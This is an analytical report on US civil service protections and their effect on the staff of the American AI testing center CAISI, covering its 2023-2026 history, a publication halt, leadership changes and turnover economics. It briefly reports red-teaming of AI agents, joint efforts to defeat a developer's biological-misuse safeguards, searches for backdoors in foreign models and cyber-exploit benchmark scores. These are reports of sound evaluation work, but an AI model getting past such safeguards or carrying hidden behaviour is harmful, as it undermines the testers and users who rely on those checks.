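An agency can remove a tester whose term is ending by declining to extend the appointment, which the law does not treat as a dismissal. CAISI's testing post was a term appointment that could begin with a one-year trial. Term staff generally gain the ordinary protections once they complete the trial, so a tester on a two-year appointment with a trial year would have them only in the second year.

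Agencies can also encourage people to leave. In early 2025, the administration's Deferred Resignation Program offered most federal employees several months' pay if they resigned. Such an offer appeals most to people who can easily find other work. A machine-learning engineer who could move to Anthropic for $350,000 a year has more reason to accept it than a colleague whose skills are useful only in government. A testing unit that offers buyouts to everyone may therefore lose the people who are hardest to replace.

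An agency can also usually reassign employees to different work at the same pay, or to another city, and dismiss those who refuse. In October 2026, Government Executive reported that the Agriculture Department was offering some staff who faced relocation across the country a chance at vacant local jobs instead. A testing unit loses a reassigned specialist even if the person stays in government.

These quieter departures probably outnumber the dismissals. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes the civil service, estimates that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026 (cited in McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). Even if all 25,406 probationary dismissals had been at science agencies, they would account for less than a quarter of that loss.

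### Reductions in force

In a reduction in force, an agency abolishes posts, usually because of reorganisation or lack of money. It must rank the affected staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. Recent recruits tend to rank low. When the agency closes a whole unit, a high rank helps a specialist only if the agency has another post he or she can fill. Staff do get 60 days' notice, which gives a departing engineer time to finish a long evaluation and show a colleague how the tools work.

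The administration used reductions in force during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025. Roughly 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including the Commerce Department, received layoff notices, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*, an article on a left-leaning news site. A judge blocked the layoffs. The law that ended the shutdown then banned reductions in force until 30 January 2026, and in December Judge Susan Illston agreed with the unions that the ban covered layoffs already under way, according to NFFE's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration From Firing Federal Workers*, a statement from one of those unions. In September 2026 the administration settled the shutdown case and agreed to withdraw its general authorisation for such layoffs. An agency that wants to put layoffs back in its shutdown plan must now give the unions 30 days' notice.

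Courts have also required agencies to follow their own procedures. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for intelligence officers whose agencies had tried to dismiss them after they worked temporarily on diversity programmes. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* explains that the agencies' regulations gave the officers the right to seek reassignment and to appeal, but not to keep their jobs.

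Specific laws can offer more protection. In September 2026, Illston struck down a plan to halve the staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, writing that the number seemed "pulled from thin air". But her ruling relied on safeguards Congress had given that agency after Hurricane Katrina, so it would not help testers at NIST (Los Angeles Times, *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*, 2026). In July 2026, a Maryland judge refused to reinstate a group of federal employees who claimed that their layoffs were ideological (Brill, *Laid-Off Fed. Workers Lose Bid For Reinstatement Injunction*, 2026).

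### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Federal law lets the president exempt posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from some civil service rules. Presidents traditionally used this exemption for political appointees. In October 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to apply it to career staff as well, in a new category called Schedule F. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, before agencies had carried it out, and in 2024 his administration issued a rule to prevent its return.

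Trump restored the category on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. OPM's final rule, published in February 2026, repealed the 2024 rule and took effect on 9 March. OPM estimated that about 50,000 posts would move into it. It also decided that employees could not challenge their reclassification, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Administration Reclassifies 50,000 Federal Employees* (2026).

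On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 people into Schedule Policy/Career. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix, and several people may hold the same position. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said 97 per cent of them were at or above grade 15, the top grade of the General Schedule.

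The people in these posts now work at will, so their agency can dismiss them without the procedures of chapters 43 and 75. They can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or take a complaint of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates such complaints. Their own agency's general counsel handles retaliation complaints instead (Defense One, 2026). The agency decides what internal process to offer. Five days after the order, Kupor's memo *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) directed agencies to a sample termination notice and templates for a grievance procedure.

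Several groups have sued. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a whistleblower organisation and an association of federal employees and retirees, mainly argues that Congress meant the exemption only for political appointees. Bednar also sees a constitutional argument that staff who already had tenure may be entitled to notice and a hearing before the government takes it away. The government moved to dismiss the suit in August 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, and the plaintiffs replied in October. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* listed no decision on the motion by mid-November, so the June order remained in force.

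### Are the people who test AI models covered?

Schedule Policy/Career almost certainly does not yet cover CAISI's technical testing staff. The appendix in Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists only three NIST job titles: senior policy advisor, supervisory policy advisor and supervisory senior policy advisor. None is for a scientist or engineer, and none resembles "Member of Technical Staff", the title of CAISI's testing post. The appendix does not list NIST's posts by unit, so one of those advisors could work for CAISI.

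A later order could add testers to Schedule Policy/Career. An agency head would have to explain in writing why a post influences policy, and OPM's director would then recommend the post to the president. The Department of Defense's *Identification of Positions for Placement in Schedule Policy and Career* (2025) suggests how broadly an agency may read the category. Its criteria include substantive work on drafting regulations and guidance, and substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. A tester who helps write NIST guidance on evaluations might meet the first criterion, and a team leader who chooses which dangers to test for might meet the second.

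Scientific posts can be listed, and the June list includes epidemiologists and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A senior official told MeriTalk there were no plans to add more posts for now, but Bednar expects more to be added. He suspects the administration began with a short list of mostly senior people to improve its chances in court.

In other cases, the administration has made the much broader claim that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, lets him dismiss career staff regardless of civil service laws. If the courts accepted this, a tester's type of appointment would matter much less. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit took the unusual step of agreeing to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, ruled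 that they violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers*). Higher courts have not yet settled the question.

### The argument over at-will employment

The administration's first argument is that elections have less effect than they should if a president can't remove officials who obstruct his programme or do their work badly. Voters elect him to carry out that programme, and he relies on officials to draft rules, interpret laws and decide how to spend money. OPM argues that at-will status gives agencies a practical way to remove people who bring partisanship into their work, engage in corruption or fail to uphold merit principles.

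The June order cites survey evidence for this. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could do so for serious underperformance. Two-thirds of senior executives report that their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers.

These figures point to a real problem, which is especially serious for a testing unit because in a team of 30 one incompetent engineer can spoil a large share of the results. But the figures measure what managers believe, and managers may give up on dismissals because their superiors or personnel offices don't support them. The figures also can't show that at-will employment is the right remedy. Congress could shorten the notice period or speed up appeals and still let someone outside the agency review the decision.

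Opponents of the change fear that the government will lose expertise and candour. Career staff are useful partly because they can tell a minister or an agency head that a plan won't work. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, says that staff who once reported waste and mismanagement will now fear for their jobs. His union represents those staff, so his view is unsurprising. In the lawsuit against OPM, the plaintiffs asked the judge to let seven affected members testify under pseudonyms, which is a little direct evidence of fear.

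Bednar's analysis of the June list casts doubt on the claim that the list is about policy. Many of the listed posts handle personnel, budgets and purchasing, and control over those functions gives political appointees more influence over everyone else's daily work. Opponents also cite the public comments on OPM's rule, 94 per cent of which were hostile, but that figure is weak evidence because unions and campaign groups can organise thousands of comments.

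The administration promises that managers will judge staff in the new category on their own merit, but the dismissal letters of February 2025 are better evidence of how those staff could be treated. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Office of Personnel Management had told agencies to cite poor performance when dismissing thousands of people whose performance nobody had reviewed. Both groups have little or no right of appeal, and the 2025 dismissals show that a false reason can go unchecked until long after staff have left.

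OPM replies that its rule forbids loyalty tests, political discrimination and the use of the category for mass layoffs. These restrictions are real, and the small size of the June list is consistent with them, but enforcement is a problem. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article, points out that an agency's head or general counsel will decide complaints against the agency, and that the general counsel may be a presidential appointee. The grounds for dismissal are also broad. They include "subversion of presidential directives", according to Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*. A manager could apply that phrase to an official who secretly blocks a lawful order, or to one who argues against it too often.

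The argument from accountability is weaker for AI testers than for policy advisors. Voters can reasonably expect a new president to change which risks the government tests for and how it responds to the results, but they have no reason to want the president to influence the results themselves, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack. An evaluator may have to report that a model from a company the White House favours is dangerous, or that a foreign model that officials have called a threat performs poorly. If a superior could dismiss the evaluator for such a result without outside review, other researchers would have reason to trust the published results less, even if nobody had interfered with them.

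Neither side's evidence directly measures whether at-will employment makes an agency work better or worse. Measuring that requires comparing agencies with more and less political control over their staff, which researchers have done for other parts of government.

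## What happened to the American AI testing center between 2023 and 2026?

Since 2023 the American testing center has been renamed twice, its mission has changed, and its leaders have turned over quickly. Officials have also reportedly restricted what it may publish. The mass dismissal of its engineers that many people expected in February 2025 did not happen. Much of this history relies on accounts from unnamed officials, so the table lists the evidence for each main event.

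| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department creates the US AI Safety Institute | Official |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves | Kelly's own announcement |
| February 2025 | NIST prepares to cut 497 people | Unnamed sources; cuts on that scale did not follow |
| March 2025 | NIST dismisses 73 people, none of them technical staff | Unnamed sources |
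| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI, with a new mission | Official |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall replaces Collin Burns as the choice for director | Official for the change, unnamed sources for the reason |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews | Unnamed sources; the White House gave only a general answer |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head | Official |
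| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Official |
| October and November 2026 | Senior staff are to report to the White House | Unnamed officials |

### The first year

The Commerce Department created the institute on President Biden's instructions, and the government announced it at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, describes its job as developing standards and guidelines for safe AI and evaluating the security of new models. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article and so a weaker source than an official record, dates Kelly's appointment to February 2024 and the initial budget of $10 million to March. FedScoop gives the same figure for the fiscal year, but neither source gives a headcount.

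OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined a consortium in early 2024 to help the institute write guidelines, while Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. The consortium had more than 280 members by December, according to the wiki. Joining did not commit a company to hand over unreleased models, which required a separate voluntary agreement. The institute signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

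The agreements soon led to tests. NIST lists two pre-deployment evaluations conducted with the British institute while Kelly was director. The American institute also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models, and it helped host the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of similar bodies.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, had stepped down at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. Kelly wrote that the government had "no other group with the technical skill or subject matter expertise" to match the institute. She did not blame the new administration in the statement that Meyer quotes, so only the timing connects her departure to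 the change of government. A few days after her announcement, the United States sent a delegation to an international AI summit in Paris without any of the institute's staff.

### The cuts that people feared and the cuts that came

On 19 February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. That was about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Axios also reported that the AI Safety Institute was "gutted", but gave no separate figure for it. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

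There was good reason to worry about the institute, since most of its staff were still on probation and Meyer thought the cuts might destroy it. Jason Green-Lowe, head of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose its ability to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. He and other critics were responding to cuts that were only planned, as some of them acknowledged.

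Axios reported in March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff. That was about 15 per cent of the number in the February story and 2 per cent of NIST's workforce. Of the 73, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. Axios did not say whether any of the other 31 worked at the institute, which could have lost administrators or lawyers but no engineers.

Axios did not explain why the second number was so much smaller. The most likely reason is that 497 was roughly the number of people NIST could easily dismiss, since Axios had reported that all of the agency's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. If NIST had exempted all its scientists and engineers as critical to its mission, the result would have been similar to what Axios found. Some people may also have resigned before NIST could dismiss them, which would have reduced the number of dismissals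 without saving any expertise.

Under the first explanation the institute's testers stayed, while under the second some left. Its later losses are poorly documented. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that the center had "experienced departures", but gave no number, dates or job titles. Staff had reason to look elsewhere in February 2025, when they expected to be dismissed and could earn far more at a laboratory. "Gutted" was wrong as a description of the dismissals, but without staff figures, nobody outside the government can tell how close later resignations came to making it true.

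### A new name and a new mission

By June 2025 temporary appointees were running much of NIST. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides by the agency's acting director, lists seven people under leadership changes, six with "acting" in their titles. The slides also announce that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would stay inside NIST and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

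At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI experts and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards. He was more combative when he announced the new name, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also promised in the same statement that the center would evaluate AI systems and ensure that they remained secure.

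The new mission gave the center more international work. According to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, from the engineering society ASME, it would review foreign AI systems for their effect on US interests and represent the country in international discussions. Under the mission statement on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff are to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The latter is a job more for diplomats and trade lawyers than for engineers.

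The center kept its core testing work. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. A cyber specialist hired in 2024 could have kept doing much the same job. But the center's stated priorities moved towards commerce and competition. Slides from March 2026 list five areas of focus (NIST, 2026): the adoption of AI in the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not name dangerous capabilities, although secure deployment could include them.

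The center did a lot of work in its first year under the new name. It published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025, and one of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. It also wrote guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes joint research with the British institute, the security company Gray Swan and several laboratories. They studied a public contest to find attacks that work against AI agents. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI models before agencies use them.

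Developers also kept working with the center. OpenAI has described joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse, and tests of its products for security problems. In spring 2026 the center signed agreements with three more companies (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which had stayed out of the consortium two years earlier. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the center had renegotiated its older ones to fit Lutnick's directives. It therefore had agreements with at least five developers fifteen months after Axios had called it gutted.

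The center published little about American models on their own. NIST's list of the center's news includes two model evaluations between the renaming and May 2026, both about DeepSeek. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that by the time the White House intervened in June, the public was already learning about unreleased American models mainly from the companies and the British institute.

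### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to direct the center. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

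MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a different account in the Washington Post, in which Burns was already director and officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press also writes that the administration hired and then fired him. The accounts disagree about whether he had formally taken up the post, but agree that his involvement was brief.

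The Post's explanation is plausible, although the department has not confirmed it. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. If the objection was to a conflict of interest, selling shares and recusal could have resolved it, as they usually do. The decision seems especially odd because, as Mitchell notes, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

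Fall was an experienced manager of government science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, three years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and a period as adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. None of these jobs was in testing advanced AI models. A director with this background can still help a technical unit because he knows how to get money and decisions from a department, but he needs time to do so.

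Fall served as director for three months before the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. An official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and, as Mitchell quotes it, mentioned no time limit. The official may have been describing a private understanding, or trying to make an awkward departure look planned.

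Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, then became the center's acting director. He had taken office as director of NIST three weeks earlier, on 30 June, and now held both jobs. NIST has thousands of employees and had gone about 18 months without a permanent head before he arrived. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director for the center "in the coming weeks". Nearly 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

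### The instruction to stop publishing

The White House intervened most directly while Fall was in charge. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* gives the details. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber security. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI, which moved part of the testing into a classified process. The center would keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

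The Journal connected the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos Preview for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The British institute had nonetheless published its main results on the same model, though there is a case for keeping details from attackers. The administration seems to have been divided. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

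A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal a general statement about a "whole-of-government effort" that neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about the story to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the Journal as its source, so it does not independently confirm the instruction.

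Budd supported the administration's aims and praised the National Security Agency's expertise. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd is a senator from the president's own party, so his objection is harder to dismiss as partisan. He raised the matter of the missing reports more than a month before August, when the Associated Press says Congress asked about them. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

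### What the center published after June

On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. The report is the best public evidence of what the center's staff could still do that summer. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the July report.

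GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its developer, Z.ai, released it on 16 June, and the center finished its assessment 22 days later. Staff ran the model on servers the center rented, and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They also found that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Competent testing teams take these precautions routinely, but an inexperienced team could easily miss them.

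The center combined results from many benchmarks on a single scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It had therefore reached their level about six months later overall and four months later in cyber.

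Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center tested that claim on PortBench, a private benchmark of its own in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that developers could have used in training, the same three models scored much closer together, at 75, 87 and 90 per cent. A government tester with a private benchmark is useful because companies are likely to quote the public one.

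The report also contains results that one might have expected the June instruction to keep secret. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. The center tested versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Anthropic and OpenAI must have cooperated, so in July the center still had skilled staff, private tests and special access to American models.

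The center assessed biological risk less thoroughly. It asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive questions and recorded how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Judging correctness requires biologists, and the center may have lacked them. It may also have preferred not to publish such sensitive results.

Officials evidently allowed this report or did not stop it. They may have exempted foreign models from the instruction. A report showing American models ahead would also have been easier to approve than one showing that an American model was dangerous. This report's cover date is 8 July, but it quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so somebody edited it shortly before release. The edit may have been just a routine update.

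Other publications followed. Posts from that summer by AISI, the British institute, include a preliminary assessment, conducted jointly with the center, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. By mid-November, NIST had also announced the center's guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. On 24 November, however, the July report on GLM-5.2 was still the latest item in the news section of the center's own page.

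The instruction therefore seems to have stopped the center from publishing reports devoted to an American company's model, since none are known after June. The center could still write guidance and assess Chinese models, with American ones as a comparison. Outsiders have had to rely on the companies, the British institute or private evaluators for detailed results about the most capable models.

### Moving closer to the White House

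The center was renamed a second time after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The center was using its new name by 12 October. The opening sentence of its mission statement changed "commercial AI systems" to "commercial SI systems", but the rest of the mission seems to have changed little.

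The plan to move the center's leaders was more important. A White House official told The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA on 12 October. A Commerce Department official added that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the center when he told it to stop publishing, and the White House was involved in running it around the time Burns lost the directorship.

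The Associated Press gave a somewhat different account on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That is a smaller change than a physical move, though it may have been a first step towards one. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Officials have not explained how the center will relate to the Super Intelligence Force, a new group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

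Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, feared that treating model safety as a national security issue would lead to secrecy and push aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

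Others thought that a center whose leaders work close to the president might gain prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had told Congress in July that the center could benefit from more resources. Test results are of little use if the people deciding what to do about a dangerous model never see them. The official who spoke to The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

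So far there is more evidence for the critics' fear than for the hope of more money. If the press accounts are right, the White House had been helping to manage the center since April and had restricted publication in that time. The budget was still $10 million a year in November, but this is weak evidence against the hope because Congress sets budgets annually and six months is a short time. The critics also have little evidence that anyone has changed a finding. No public account alleges an order to falsify a result, which is different from a decision not to publish one.

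The center was never fully independent, because Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, could already change its name, mission and agreements with companies. The move would bring its leaders closer to officials who also run the president's AI policy, while the engineers would presumably stay at NIST and depend on managers in another building to defend an unwelcome result.

### What did the damage

As far as the public evidence shows, the 2025 dismissals did little direct damage to the center's technical work. The March dismissals at NIST included no technical staff, and the center later signed more agreements and published demanding evaluations. Burns, who had experience inside two laboratories, is the most important person the center is known to have lost through dismissal. The way he was dismissed may also deter other candidates from industry.

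Resignations may have done far more harm, but nobody outside the government can measure it without a headcount. The budget gives a rough idea of the center's size, since $10 million would cover between 50 and 82 salaries in the range for its testing post if it paid for nothing else. The center may also have guest researchers and others whose pay comes from elsewhere. In a unit of 50, five departures would remove a tenth of the staff and could include everyone who knew how to run a particular kind of test.

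Changes of leadership are better documented. Between February 2025 and November 2026 the center lost its first director, dropped a second within days and kept a third for three months. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, represented it in NIST's slides of March 2026. Engineers can keep running tests through such a period, but a permanent director has more time than an acting one to negotiate access with companies, argue for money and resist a bad instruction. A permanent director might not have prevented the halt in publication, though, because the post was filled when the instruction came.

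The center has been short of money from the start, so the change of government did not cause the shortage. It received $10 million in the last fiscal year under Biden's control and the same amount in each of the next two, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Over that period, the new administration added the study of foreign models and 17 tasks from its AI Action Plan, so the same budget had to cover more work.

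The limits on publication harmed people outside the center first. The center's staff kept their skills, and the White House could lift the limits with another instruction. But more scientists who want to publish may resign because of them. The July report on GLM-5.2 shows that the center could still run difficult evaluations a year and a half after Kelly left, but not how many of the people who wrote it were still there by the end of the year.

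## What does a testing programme lose when its staff leave?

There are no public staff figures for the American center, so outsiders cannot tell from its history what it has lost through departures. A rough answer has to come from arithmetic and from research on other public bodies, where economists and auditors have had access to staff records.

### The output of one post

Suppose that each person who takes a testing post stays for *T* years. A newcomer starts with no output and reaches full output steadily over *r* years, which costs half of *r* in lost work. After the person leaves, the post stands empty for *h* years. Over the whole cycle, the post delivers

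(*T* − *r*/2) / (*T* + *h*)

of what a fully trained person would have produced in the same time. If learning and hiring take six months each, four-year stays give 83 per cent of full output and two-year stays give 70 per cent.

| Length of stay | Output with a six-month vacancy | Output with no vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 70% | 88% |
| 4 years | 83% | 94% |
| 8 years | 91% | 97% |

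A post produces more output when staff stay two years with no vacancy between them than when they stay four years with one. A unit that relies on short tours of duty can therefore recover much of the loss by choosing each successor before the post becomes vacant. Faster training helps less. With two-year stays, shortening the vacancy by three months raises output from 70 to 78 per cent, while shortening the learning period by three months raises it to 75 per cent.

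The formula treats each post separately, so it understates how much departures disrupt a testing unit. A cyber-range test needs a security specialist, an infrastructure engineer and someone skilled in elicitation at the same time. With two-year stays and six-month vacancies, each post is filled 80 per cent of the time. If the vacancies arise independently, all three posts are filled at once only 51 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent with four-year stays. Simultaneous departures are worse, because nobody remains to train the newcomers or choose between applicants. If learning and hiring each take a year as a result, two-year stays deliver half of full output.

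Other losses don't fit into the formula. Even a successor who works at full speed may never discover what tacit knowledge the previous tester had. A developer that trusted one team with an unreleased model may want to renegotiate with the next. The formula also assumes that the people who remain work as well as they did before, but research on American civil servants gives some reason to doubt this.

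### Who leaves after an election

Until recently, a change of president caused few departures among career staff. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) compared departures in a president's first year with those in other years, using the records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. The comparison controlled for each person's agency, occupation, age and length of service, and for local unemployment.

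Among career senior executives, the 7,000 or so permanent managers just below the political appointees, the annual departure rate rose from 7.7 to 9.3 per cent in a president's first year, or about 110 extra departures across the government. Among staff in grades 13 to 15, the closest match to a testing unit's engineers, the rate fell by 0.4 percentage points from its usual 4.4 per cent. Bolton and his co-authors suspect that some stayed to compete for the jobs their superiors had left, since the fall was largest in grade 15.

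Departures also depended on the president's attitude to an agency. The researchers used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and counted how often each agency's subject came up in the State of the Union address. They estimated that about 20 per cent of senior executives would normally leave over three years, but that 26 per cent would leave an agency whose outlook clashed with a new president's and whose work he rarely mentioned. The effect of the clash faded after the third year.

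Their explanation starts from what an official gets out of the job. In simplified form, it is

*u* = *λw* − (1 − *λ*)(1 − *α*)²(*p* − *x*)²,

where *w* is pay and benefits, *λ* is the weight the official puts on them, *p* is the policy the president wants, *x* is the policy the official wants, and *α* is the official's influence over what the agency does, from 0 to 1. Disagreement costs an official with full influence nothing. If influence falls from one half to zero, the same disagreement costs four times as much. Senior executives have the most influence to lose, which fits the pattern of departures. A tester may have no say in national policy but a good deal over what the unit tests and publishes, so a ban on publication could have a similar effect on someone with no interest in party politics.

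In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) reached a similar conclusion about turnover from different data. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify many employees' party. Political appointees came and went with their party's presidents, but they found no such cycle among career staff.

Both studies cover years when presidents did not try to dismiss career staff in large numbers, so they show how well the civil service was insulated then, but not how it would respond to dismissals like those of 2025. Bolton and colleagues also had no data on classified jobs and counted only people who left the federal government, so they would not count a tester who moved to another federal agency as a loss.

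### The work of those who stay

Career staff who stay may do their jobs less well under a president of the other party. Spenkuch and his co-authors studied procurement officers, who manage government contracts with private suppliers. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of his or her own party and of the other party, so lasting differences between officers could not explain the result. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. In the 2021 version of the study, they estimated the extra overrun at 8 per cent of the average overrun.

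The officers did not change how they chose contractors or what types of contract they used, so the trouble arose while they were supervising the work. The researchers attribute it to lower morale, and surveys of federal employees support this explanation. The effect is modest, but it appeared among people whose jobs were secure.

Mark Richardson, a political scientist, surveyed federal executives about politicisation for an article in *The Journal of Politics*. Those who disagreed with their political superiors were more likely to think that politics had taken over their agency. Executives who thought so were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build their subject expertise. The survey cannot establish the cause, because someone already unhappy at work may both see politics everywhere and stop learning. Still, the finding about expertise matters for a testing unit because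 it means that expertise can decline before anyone resigns.

In Gailmard and Patty's (2007) model, officials can invest in knowledge that is useful only in their present job. Pay does not reward that investment, so the legislature has to reward it with discretion over policy. Discretion attracts only officials who care about policy, so the government gets experts who have their own views on it. If an elected government takes away that discretion to keep those views in check, it also removes the reason to become an expert.

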